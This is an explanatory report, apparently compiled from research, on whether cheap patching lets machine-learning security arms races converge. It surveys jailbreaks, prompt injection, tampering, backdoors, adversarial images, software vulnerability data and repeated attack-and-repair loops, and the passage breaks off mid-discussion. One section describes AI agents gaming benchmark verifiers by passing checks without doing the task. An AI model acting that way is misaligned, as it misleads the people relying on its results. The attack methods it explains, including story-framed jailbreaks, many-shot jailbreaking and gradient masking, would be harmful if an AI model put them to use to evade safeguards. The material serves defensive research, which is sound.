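# Does cheap patching of single attacks decide whether a machine-learning security arms race converges?

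## What it means to patch an attack, and when repeated patching ends

Machine-learning security is the study of how people deliberately make trained models misbehave and how developers can stop them. Much of the work follows a cycle. Someone finds an attack that produces an outcome the developer meant to rule out. The attack may be an input, a batch of training data or a change to the model itself. The developer changes the system until that attack no longer works, and then someone looks for another. A patch is the change the developer makes to stop an attack that has already been discovered.

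What counts as an attack depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change, what resources they have, and what they must achieve to succeed. An attacker who can only change a photograph's pixels by an invisible amount has a much harder job than one who can download the whole model and retrain it, and a defence against pixel changes does not protect against retraining.

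Most of the cases come from four research areas. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gets them wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that this problem is well defined. For example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and researchers measure the damage by the classifier's accuracy on a test set.

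A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a language model's safeguards, so that the model gives, for instance, weapon instructions it would normally refuse to give. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Developers respond partly by training the model to refuse and partly by using classifier safeguards, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs.

Tampering means changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), usually by further training, to remove its safeguards. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developers cannot recall them afterward.

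Poisoning means planting data that changes what a model learns. If the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in the corner of a picture, it is a backdoor.

These areas differ in what a defender can still do once an attack is known. A hosted chatbot stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can still change it. For open-weight models, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) states that developers have no way to mitigate vulnerabilities after release.

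### What a patch covers

Patchability is how easily a defender can stop one discovered attack without harming the system's normal use. The definition includes normal use because a defender could otherwise stop every attack on a chatbot by switching it off.

Security engineers usually distinguish between fixing a vulnerability and mitigating it. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation, such as a traffic filter, leaves the code in place but makes it harder to exploit. A neural network has no faulty line of code to delete, so "patch" here means either response, provided it stops the discovered attack.

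*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, warned that patching a model might require expensive retraining, which could worsen performance on innocent inputs, and that in some cases it might not be feasible. That warning is fair for repairs to a model's own weights, but a company that hosts its model has cheaper options because it can also change the filters around it. Rando and colleagues describe hosted models that receive constant updates as new attacks appear, often without announcement.

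Whether an attack is "patchable" depends on what counts as the attack, as well as on how much effort the patch takes. An attack instance is a single working input or dataset. An attack method is a procedure that produces many instances, and an attack family includes all the attacks that exploit the same weakness. Suppose someone gets bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot by asking for them as a bedtime story. That prompt is an instance, and a filter that matches its exact wording stops it with almost no effort. Wrapping requests in stories is a method, and stopping it without refusing harmless requests for stories takes real work. The family might be all the attacks that work because the model reacts to how a request is presented rather than to what it asks for, and perhaps nobody knows how to fix that weakness.

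Calling a vulnerability "unpatchable" is unclear unless the writer specifies whether the word applies to a single attack or a whole class. Sinha and colleagues use it for classes, and recommend that security teams record each specific attack within a class as a separate vulnerability. They borrow this scheme from ordinary software, where one public catalogue lists types of weakness and another lists individual flaws. Their example is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Engineers consider the class unpatchable in general, but they patch known exploits where they can and add safeguards that make new ones harder to develop.

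Some families of attack have a general fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands separate from data, so the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) explains that the model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from those before it. A developer can block any particular injected instruction, but has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

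A patch can stop a single prompt, a whole family of attacks, or something in between. Its reach is the number of attacks it stops besides the one already discovered. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured reach and side effects together. They collected 50 jailbreaks for each of eight open-weight models, all shown to work on that model. On four of the models, they tested patches that used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. For each jailbreak, they had a language model write 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, misspellings, and translations into French and Spanish) and ten similar but harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts kept the structure of the original request, and half reused its alarming words.

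On a small Gemma model, a steering method called AST raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 18% to 87%, but it also cut the share of similar harmless prompts that the model answered from 99% to 28%, so it hardly counts as a repair. Another method, AdaSteer, refused 88% of the harmful prompts on the same model and still answered 87% of the harmless ones, so a patch can block many harmful prompts without losing as many harmless answers as AST did. On a Llama model, each of the four methods reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by at least 23 percentage points.

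A developer could easily miss this kind of damage. With a third method, CAST, the Gemma model lost only about half a point on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge for language models, while its answers to harmless neighbouring prompts fell by 22 points. The 87% figure probably overstates how well the patch works, because all the harmful variants stay close to the original prompt and nobody in the experiment was trying to get round the patch.

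### Three meanings of "converges"

An arms race can converge in at least three ways, which need separate names because people confuse them. Exhaustion means no attacks are left. Deterrence means the next attack takes more money or effort than attackers will spend. Agreement means researchers reach the same conclusion about whether a defence works, which may well be that it fails.

Defenders can deter attackers without patching every possible attack. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has argued on mathematical grounds that patching every attack is impossible for language models. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, he proposes aiming instead for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He calls this an economic equilibrium and expects defenders to maintain it through continual testing, updates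 and quick recovery from successful attacks.

How robust a defence appears depends on how people test it. In a static evaluation, researchers run the defence against a fixed list of attacks that predate it. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. Static and adaptive tests can give very different results for the same system, since a defender who has seen the list can patch every attack on it and still be vulnerable to a new one. False security is the gap between a defence's reported robustness and the robustness that a later adaptive attack shows.

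Rando and colleagues think that false security is now harder to detect than it was for image classifiers, and note that several defences for language models turned out to be weaker than their original evaluations suggested. They also complain that unannounced updates leave outside researchers unsure which version they tested and unable to repeat one another's results. A company could therefore improve deterrence by releasing updates that make attacks harder each month, while those same updates make it harder for outsiders to tell, or agree on, whether security has improved.

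### The claim and what would count against it

The claim under test is that patchability explains why some lines of robustness research go through cycles of false security while others reach clear, agreed verdicts. The claim is appealing because an easy patch lets the defender answer each attack with a new version, which passes the existing tests because those tests are the old attacks. Its real robustness stays unknown until someone makes the effort to build an adaptive attack, and then the defender patches again. Where no patch is possible, one convincing attack can settle the matter because there is no new version to argue about.

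This gives two predictions. The first is that settings where attacks are easy to patch will show repeated false security. An area where defenders patched freely and their reported robustness still held up against strong adaptive attacks would count against this prediction. So would an area of easy patching where researchers saw through the defences at once and never had to revise their opinion. Supporting the prediction takes more than one collapse in reported robustness, because a single inflated result could come from one careless paper.

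Where nothing can be patched after release, the prediction is that a verdict will come early and last. Evidence against it would be a series of defences in such a setting that each looked strong when published and was later broken, because false security would then have arisen without patching, its supposed cause. An early verdict that proved wrong would also count against the prediction.

The claim can't be refuted unless the unit being patched is fixed. Jailbreaks look patchable if the unit is a single prompt and unpatchable if it is a whole family. Someone who picks the prompt whenever a field shows false security, and the family whenever it shows a firm verdict, can make patchability explain every case. The definition above fixes the unit as the single discovered attack and treats how far its patch extends as a separate property, called reach. Even if patchability then matched the outcomes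 across fields, the cause might be something that accompanies it, such as the quality of the testing.

### Fixed guardrails and updated ones

Theoretical results are mixed on whether patching is futile, and they differ mainly in whether the defender may keep updating.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, presents a proof that no fixed set of guardrails (filters, policies, classifiers and monitoring) stops every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

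The argument runs roughly as follows. For any prompt that the policy forbids, consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a remark about the weather to the front of a harmful prompt makes another harmful prompt. So the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could verify it for at least one. A program could then work through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first success and output that prompt. This program needs only about log n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for everything else, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. That contradicts the verified statement, so there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot verify.

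Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, whose context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) are finite but far too large to test in full.

The statement that defeats the checker is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, so concluding that some harmful prompt gets through requires a further step. The argument must also assume that the guardrails let ordinary users in, since a filter that blocks everything blocks every attack. The paper's practical advice still holds despite these doubts. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for attacks and adding rules, because the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones.

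Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a defender who does exactly that, and use a small example to show why this matters. The possible attacks are listed in order, and the defence in round t stops the first t of them. Each defence is incomplete, consistent with Vassilev's theorem, but every attack on the list stops working at some round and never works again.

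### When patching finishes the job

The model that Majumdar and Chavan build on this idea is simple. A system has N possible attacks, some or all of them open at the start. In each round, testing or real incidents bring some open attacks to light, and the defender patches them. Let T be the first round at which no attack remains open. Under the conditions below, T is finite with probability 1, and

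P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

where ε is the least chance, in any round, of finding any given attack that is still open.

Each attack escapes discovery in a given round with probability at most 1 − ε, so it is still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks is still open is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the bound N(1 − ε)^t. After ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, this chance is at most δ. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with N, whereas halving ε doubles it. With ε at one in a thousand, 1,000 attacks need about 11,500 rounds for 99% confidence that none is still open, and a million attacks need about 18,400. On this account, a large attack surface is less of a problem than one attack that testers rarely find.

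The conclusion that repeated patching ends depends mostly on its conditions, and each can fail in an easily recognised way. There are three conditions besides the finite number of attacks.

Discovery has to be persistent, meaning that every open attack must always have at least a chance ε of being found, whatever has happened so far. A red team (people whom a developer asks to attack its own system) that only tries variations on last month's jailbreaks has no chance of finding some attacks, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those. Majumdar and Chavan show that the chance of discovery may instead shrink over time, as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite. A chance that falls like 1/t is enough, but one that falls like 1/t² gives no guarantee.

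Repair has to be effective, meaning that the defender must close every reported attack by the next round, not just detect it. Real repairs often fall short. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a software experiment in which the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds where the defender had changed the code.

The system must also have perfect retention, meaning that every earlier patch keeps working after later changes to the system. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, because further training can disturb anything the model learned before. People tend to take retention for granted because repairs to everyday objects generally last.

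Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that repeated patching can go badly even with one of the simplest kinds of classifier. They studied adversarial training, in which a developer generates attacks on the current model, retrains the model to withstand them, and repeats. Their classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and decides by the sign of the total.

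Retraining a model against the latest attack can make it vulnerable to the previous one again. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. The model starts with a positive weight on this feature. The attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and +0.2, and retraining on those examples makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the original averages the other way, to +0.4 and −0.4, and retraining makes the weight positive again, so the first attack works once more.

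If the data contain enough features of this sort, the weights never settle. They keep cycling because the developer answers only the latest attack. A good defence exists that ignores these features, and Balcan and colleagues proved that it is the only classifier in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its move alone. The proof covers linear classifiers that the developer retrains fully in every round, so it shows that endless cycling is possible but doesn't establish that it must happen to a large network.

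Since a new version does not automatically keep blocking earlier attacks, Majumdar and Chavan suggest checking that it does. The developer keeps a growing list of known attacks, which every new version must block, and a list of harmless requests, which every new version must let through. The second list rules out a defence that blocks everything. A computer can check a finite list, but a guarantee for a whole family of attacks would need a precise description of the family and an argument that covers all of it.

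### When new attacks keep becoming possible

So far N has been fixed, but real systems gain new abilities, and new attacks come with them. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, the attacker fills a long prompt with demonstrations of a model behaving badly until the target model does the same. This was impossible when models could only read short prompts.

Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the set of attacks grow. Each attack has its own chance of discovery, counted from the round when the attack first becomes possible. If repair and retention still hold, the probability that a given attack is still open shrinks towards zero over the rounds. With probability 1, every attack that ever becomes possible is eventually closed for good.

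A guarantee that each attack will eventually be closed is much weaker than exhaustion. Suppose that one new attack becomes possible in every round and the defender closes it in the next. No attack lasts more than a round, so the guarantee holds, yet some attack is open at every moment. An attacker does not care which one it is. The original bound does not help here, because N has no final value and the chances of discovery may have no common minimum above zero.

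If the developer stops the growth, the defender can again exhaust the attacks. Any fixed limit on the length of an interaction allows only finitely many attacks, and in the model the defender closes them all within a finite time. A product that gains longer memory and new tools every few months never gets this benefit.

### A thousand attacks in twenty families

A numerical example shows how much reach and retention matter. Suppose 1,000 attacks start out open, and each round of testing picks one of the 1,000 at random. If that attack is still open, the defender patches it, and the patch stops only that attack.

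When k attacks remain open, a round finds one of them with probability k/1,000, so the average wait for the next discovery is 1,000/k rounds. Adding up these waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 1 gives 1,000 × H(1000), or about 7,485 rounds, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. On average, the defender closes half of the attacks in about the first 693 rounds, while the last attack alone takes 1,000 rounds.

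If the same attacks are sorted into 20 families of 50, and one patch closes a whole family, the sum becomes 20 × H(20), or about 72 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan derive both formulas. They also warn that a large family can stay open for a long time if testers rarely come across it, however good the patch would be. An example with equal families, like this one, doesn't show that problem.

They also allow for patches that sometimes fail. If a patch closes its family only half the time, and failed patches do no harm to earlier ones, the race still ends but takes twice as long, about 144 rounds in total. (This figure and those in the next two paragraphs are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the paper.)

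Poor retention, by contrast, can keep patching from ever finishing, even if every patch works at first. Suppose each closed family has a 1% chance per round of reopening, perhaps because a later update undid the repair, and each open family has a 5% chance per round of being the one that testing hits. In the long run, an average of one family in six will be open, or about 3.3 out of 20. All 20 may occasionally be closed at once, but that will not last, and another ten thousand rounds of the same patching would not change the average.

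When each patch stops only one attack, the same 1% chance per round that a closed attack reopens leaves about 909 of the 1,000 attacks open on average, because an open attack has only a 0.1% chance per round of being repaired. Patches that stop a whole family of attacks protect against forgetting because the defender repairs each family much more often than it could repair each single attack.

Every patch in the example takes no time or resources, yet the outcome still ranges from patching that ends after 72 rounds to patching that never ends. This counts against any theory based only on how easy patches are to make, and it suggests that reach and retention deserve at least as much attention in the historical cases.

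### Making attacks a bad investment

A defender who cannot block every attack may still make attacking unprofitable. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines this possibility for company networks. In its model, an attacker moves through a network collecting rewards, and the defender divides a fixed budget among the possible routes, which raises the attacker's cost of using them. The paper compares a defender who knows every weakness in advance and commits to the best fixed plan with one who knows nothing at first and shifts money towards each route after someone attacks it.

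Over enough rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender falls to the level that the best fixed plan would have allowed. This holds if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move the budget without penalty. The result concerns gradual changes in the cost of an attack. Barth and colleagues deliberately leave out the patch-by-patch contest, where that cost jumps when a patch arrives, and treat many small jumps as a gradual change. In their model, the attacker never runs out of routes, because no amount of money fully secures one.

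Majumdar and Chavan put patching back into the economics. They picture a race over one vulnerability. The attacker chooses how much effort, a, to spend on searching, pays c for each unit of it, and finds the vulnerability at rate r times a. Meanwhile the defender is searching too and finds it at rate m. If the defender gets there first, the opportunity is gone. If the attacker does, the exploit earns v per unit of time until the defender repairs it, which happens at rate μ and so takes 1/μ on average. The attacker's expected profit is

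(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defences before deciding how hard to search (this order of play is what makes it a Stackelberg game). The very first unit of effort is the most productive, and brings in vr/(mμ). If that is no more than its cost c, searching never pays, and the attacker's best choice is not to start. Rearranged, the condition for deterrence is

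mμ ≥ vr/c

The rate of discovery times the rate of repair has to reach a threshold. More valuable exploits and more productive searching raise the threshold, and more expensive searching lowers it. Cheap patching helps by making a high repair rate μ affordable, but fast repair is not enough by itself, because as either rate approaches zero, the other has to grow without limit. The model has no separate symbol for how much a patch covers, because it includes only one vulnerability. Coverage would presumably show up in r, since a patch that closes a whole family of vulnerabilities leaves the attacker less to find next time.

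With the paper's illustrative values (v = 4, r = c = 1), the threshold is 4. A defender who starts with both rates at 1 loses the race half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one is enough to deter the attacker.

A defender who can afford to reach the threshold may still choose not to. Suppose that a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time, each unit of discovery rate costs 1.5, and each unit of repair rate costs 2. Majumdar and Chavan calculate that the policy with the lowest total cost then has a discovery rate of about 1.09 and a repair rate of about 1.63, which leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise. Reaching the threshold would cost more than the attacks it prevented.

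## Software vulnerabilities: the setting where a patch is best defined

Ordinary software comes closer than a neural network to the conditions under which repeated patching eventually fixes every vulnerability. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its developers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. The mistake is in particular lines of code. A developer can rewrite those lines, run the attack again to check that it fails, run the program's usual tests to check that everything else still works, and send every user the new version, which protects everyone who installs it.

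Patching a single vulnerability can take considerable work. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, examined 131 vulnerabilities in five popular open-source programs. They found that the average patch had 54 lines of code across four functions and came out about seven weeks after the flaw became public, although 43% of patches took a week or less. Bug reports showed the developers' work on 21 of the flaws, nine of which took two to six attempts to patch correctly. One flaw in ProFTPD, a file-transfer server, took five attempts over 96 days.

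A full patch is slow partly because it has to keep all the program's features. While users wait, they can sometimes change a setting so that the faulty code never runs. Huang and colleagues found such a setting for only a quarter of the flaws they checked, and it was often crude. For example, one web server had a flaw in the code for a single type of login, and the only setting that avoided it switched off every type of login.

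A patch also does nothing for a machine that hasn't installed it. Stagefright, a flaw that became public in July 2015, let attackers run their own code on Android phones, in some cases by sending a multimedia message. It affected almost a billion devices. A patch existed by August, but many phone models still had no usable version of it when Huang and colleagues wrote.

### Do a program's flaws run out?

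In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted whether publishing flaws reduces break-ins at all, because users install patches so slowly.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it along with a patch leads to break-ins on machines whose owners are slow to update. Call the cost of these C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. The attacker then exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the flaw becomes public anyway, which adds C_pub. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

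p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p has to exceed 80%. A chance that high is plausible only if a program has so few flaws that searchers could run out of new ones to find.

Rescorla tested whether the supply of flaws runs out, using reports from a US government database on four systems released between 1996 and 2000: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). If it does, reports should have become rarer as each system aged. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the counts, and neither showed a significant decline for any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws produced a downward trend, with a half-life of about two and a half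 years, but he regarded this as a best case. Newer programs cannot yet have any old flaws, so pooling makes old flaws look rare and exaggerates the decline.

This is weak evidence of an endless supply. The samples were small, and Rescorla said the data were poor. The database did not record when each flaw entered the code, so he had to infer this from the earliest version listed as affected.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, read through old versions of the OpenBSD source code to get better dates for when each flaw was introduced. OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers had long put security first and whose every code change is public. Over seven and a half years and fifteen releases, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 had been there from the start. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using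 a statistical model fitted to the data, Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found.

So the original flaws were running out, but slowly. Half of those reported took at least 2.6 years to be found. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline from less data. Meanwhile, the developers introduced the other 53 flaws in new or altered code, including 14 in a single release that changed only about 420,000 lines. Five of those 14 were in newly added security software.

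Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. A program can therefore become safer as it ages without ever coming close to running out of flaws, if its developers change it slowly enough.

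All these studies count reports, which depend on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of that effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a falling count might mean only that fewer people were working on them. The data also end by 2020, before AI agents could search code on a large scale, and a much bigger search could find flaws that two decades of human effort missed.

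### How often two people find the same flaw

The fewer flaws a program has, the more often people searching independently should find the same ones. One critic told Rescorla that this matched his own experience, and Rescorla (2004) replied on a mailing list that the question was open and needed more study.

In 2017, the research organisation RAND published figures for a private collection of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. CyberScoop reported that others had found about 5.7% of such a stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* put the figure for the first 90 days below 1%, but cautioned that the collection was small and perhaps unusual.

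At that rate, an attacker with 100 zero-days would lose about six in a year, so patching whatever defenders happen to find does little damage to a stockpile. The rates are also far below the 80% in the example above, but they may be underestimates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) counts a collision only when somebody else both discovers and discloses the flaw, which leaves out anyone who finds it and keeps it secret. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the supply of flaws is large, since searchers may look in different places.

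### When the attacker can read the patch

Replaying the original attack against a patched program shows only that the patch stops that attack. Some recent experiments let an attacker study the patch and try again.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the source of the 115 attacker wins in 117 rounds, AI agents played both sides in five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions. The defending agent changed the code, and the attacking agent could read the change before responding. The defender also saw the attacker's exploits. Both agents' sessions and the altered software carried over from round to round.

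Because of this, the 117 rounds come from a smaller number of continuing contests and are not separate trials. A weakness that the defender fails to remove in one round is still there in the next, so one flaw can produce a long run of attacker wins. The attacker also won whenever a repair failed to build or broke the program's normal functions, so a win did not require a new exploit. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it.

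The same experiments also produced a less lopsided result. After the original exploit stopped working, a different one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The defender was halfway through a repair during some of those intervals, and the intervals aren't independent of one another.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of contest part of the repair process. One agent writes an exploit, and another patches the program until the exploit fails. The patched program then becomes the next target. Every new exploit that works goes on a permanent list, and the final patch has to block every exploit on it. A program separate from both agents runs the exploits and decides the outcome.

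The experiment covered 101 publicly known vulnerabilities, with up to four further rounds of attack on each. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original exploit. Among the runs that reached each round, the agent's success rate was 41%, 37%, 53% and 50%, with no clear decline. Four runs were still producing working exploits when they hit the four-round limit. Only eight runs reached the fourth round, so the later figures are rough, and some of the new exploits may have been close variants of earlier ones.

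Human developers leave similar gaps. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues demonstrated an attack that still worked after the official patch. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, where a malicious archive could write files outside the folder meant to hold them. The developers understood the flaw and patched the right place in 2016, adding a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. But the check compared characters instead of whole folder names, so a neighbouring folder whose name began with that folder's name also passed. The developers took more than nine years to close this gap.

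The extra rounds of attack did help the patches block more unseen exploits. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the finished patches, along with patches that an agent had written in a single pass, against exploits that the agents had never seen. The share blocked rose from 78.1% to 84.7% among exploits that the official patch stops, and from 42.1% to 62.5% among those it misses. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still cheap.

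Retention was also good. Fifteen runs each produced two or more new exploits, so a later patch could have reopened a hole that an earlier one had closed. The final replay of the list found no such case, since code doesn't change unless someone edits it.

A working exploit also settles whether a particular patch was complete. No comparable test can show that a program has no flaws left, so Rescorla and the OpenBSD researchers had to infer it from counts of reports and could disagree.

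### Repairing the tests that grade AI agents

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated attack and repair to benchmarks for AI agents. Each task in these benchmarks has a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent has done the task. Agents can cheat by producing whatever the verifier checks for without doing the work. Leading models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks across five benchmarks without seeing the verifier's code.

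The repair loop has three roles. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer patches the verifier against each successful trick, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the patch hasn't blocked real solutions. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers share patches that might help with other tasks.

Zhong and colleagues tested the patched verifiers against stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash, which had played the hacker and the fixer. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, the success rate fell from 62% to zero for attacks based on publicly reported tricks, and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 when it invented its own. The gains were smaller on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line jobs, where the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known tricks and from 39% to 17% for the attacking model's own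 tricks. The patched verifiers also accepted fewer honest solutions, 65% instead of 76%.

The number of tasks each patch protects probably explains much of the difference. All the KernelBench tasks use the same verifier, so a patch from one task protects the rest. The final version of the verifier for the task that Zhong and colleagues tested contained patches from 13 other tasks and none of its own. Terminal Bench tasks have much less in common, and some can't be patched at all. One asks the agent to erase a file securely, but secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion from where the verifier runs.

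On KernelBench, the loop's final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution in the tests. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver there with one fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of loading custom code, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method. The researchers then had the fixer relax the excessive restrictions, after which the verifier accepted more than 90% of honest solutions and still stopped every attack.

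Relaxing an intermediate version in the same way exposed a relapse that the strict blocking had concealed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the verifier from the second iteration and 61% against the one from the fifth, before falling to zero by the eighth. Retention failed in another way near the end, at the eleventh iteration. The fixer noticed that it was rejecting honest solutions and corrected much of the problem, but then overwrote its correction when it imported shared patches from other tasks.

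On KernelBench, the hacker was still finding new tricks when the run stopped after 14 iterations, although the outside attacks had been failing since the eighth. In a simpler version of the loop, the hacker could not read the verifier and the fixers shared nothing. After two iterations, the hacker found no more ways to cheat, yet 52% of attempts with publicly known tricks still worked, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as it had before any patching. The same model wrote the patches in both versions, so the false appearance of security in the simpler one came from a weaker search and patches that applied only to a single task, not from any difficulty in patching.

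## Adversarial images: a decade of broken defences and one that lasted

Attacks on an image classifier are easier to search for than flaws in software. A computer can use the same mathematics that trained a neural network to find inputs that fool it, while no formula lists the bugs in a compiled program. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, draws this comparison in a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Being able to search for attacks this way makes a defence simple to check in principle, yet for years researchers published defences that failed as soon as someone else tested them properly.

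In the talk's example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After changes too small for a person to notice, the classifier labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence.

### The attacker's problem

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may change each number by up to 8. This is the 8/255 limit mentioned earlier, or about 0.031 when researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

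The attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the attacker's change to the image. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and chooses δ to raise it.

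The usual way to do this is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows for each number whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

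The limit of 8/255 is a convention, and a real attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign need not respect it. But some limit is necessary, because an attacker who can change the picture freely can replace the cat with a dog. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that unlimited attacks can typically get past any defence, so they are more useful for checking the test than for representing a realistic threat.

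### Blocking an image and blocking a method

A developer who finds one adversarial photograph can easily stop it, for example by storing it with its correct label. But a single photograph has about 10^3,780 permitted versions, because each of its 3,072 numbers can usually take 17 values within the limit.

A great many of those versions work as attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar levels of loss. The endpoints of different runs were about as far apart as random points within the limit. Blocking one of these altered images leaves the attacker many others that work about as well.

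Blocking an attack method looked more promising, but a defence can easily do this without removing the adversarial images. PGD follows the gradient, so it stops finding these images if the defence makes the gradient zero, random or wrong. This is called gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the deliberately trivial example of an undefended network whose output scores are rounded very finely. The rounded scores are flat almost everywhere, so a naive attack has no gradient to follow. An attacker can still work out the slope by comparing the scores at nearby points, or can simply remove the rounding.

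### Defensive distillation

One influential defence worked in much the same way, though its inventors did not intend it to. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network normally, then trained a second on the first one's probabilities (say, 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1) instead of the bare labels. During training, but not afterwards, they divided the output scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities.

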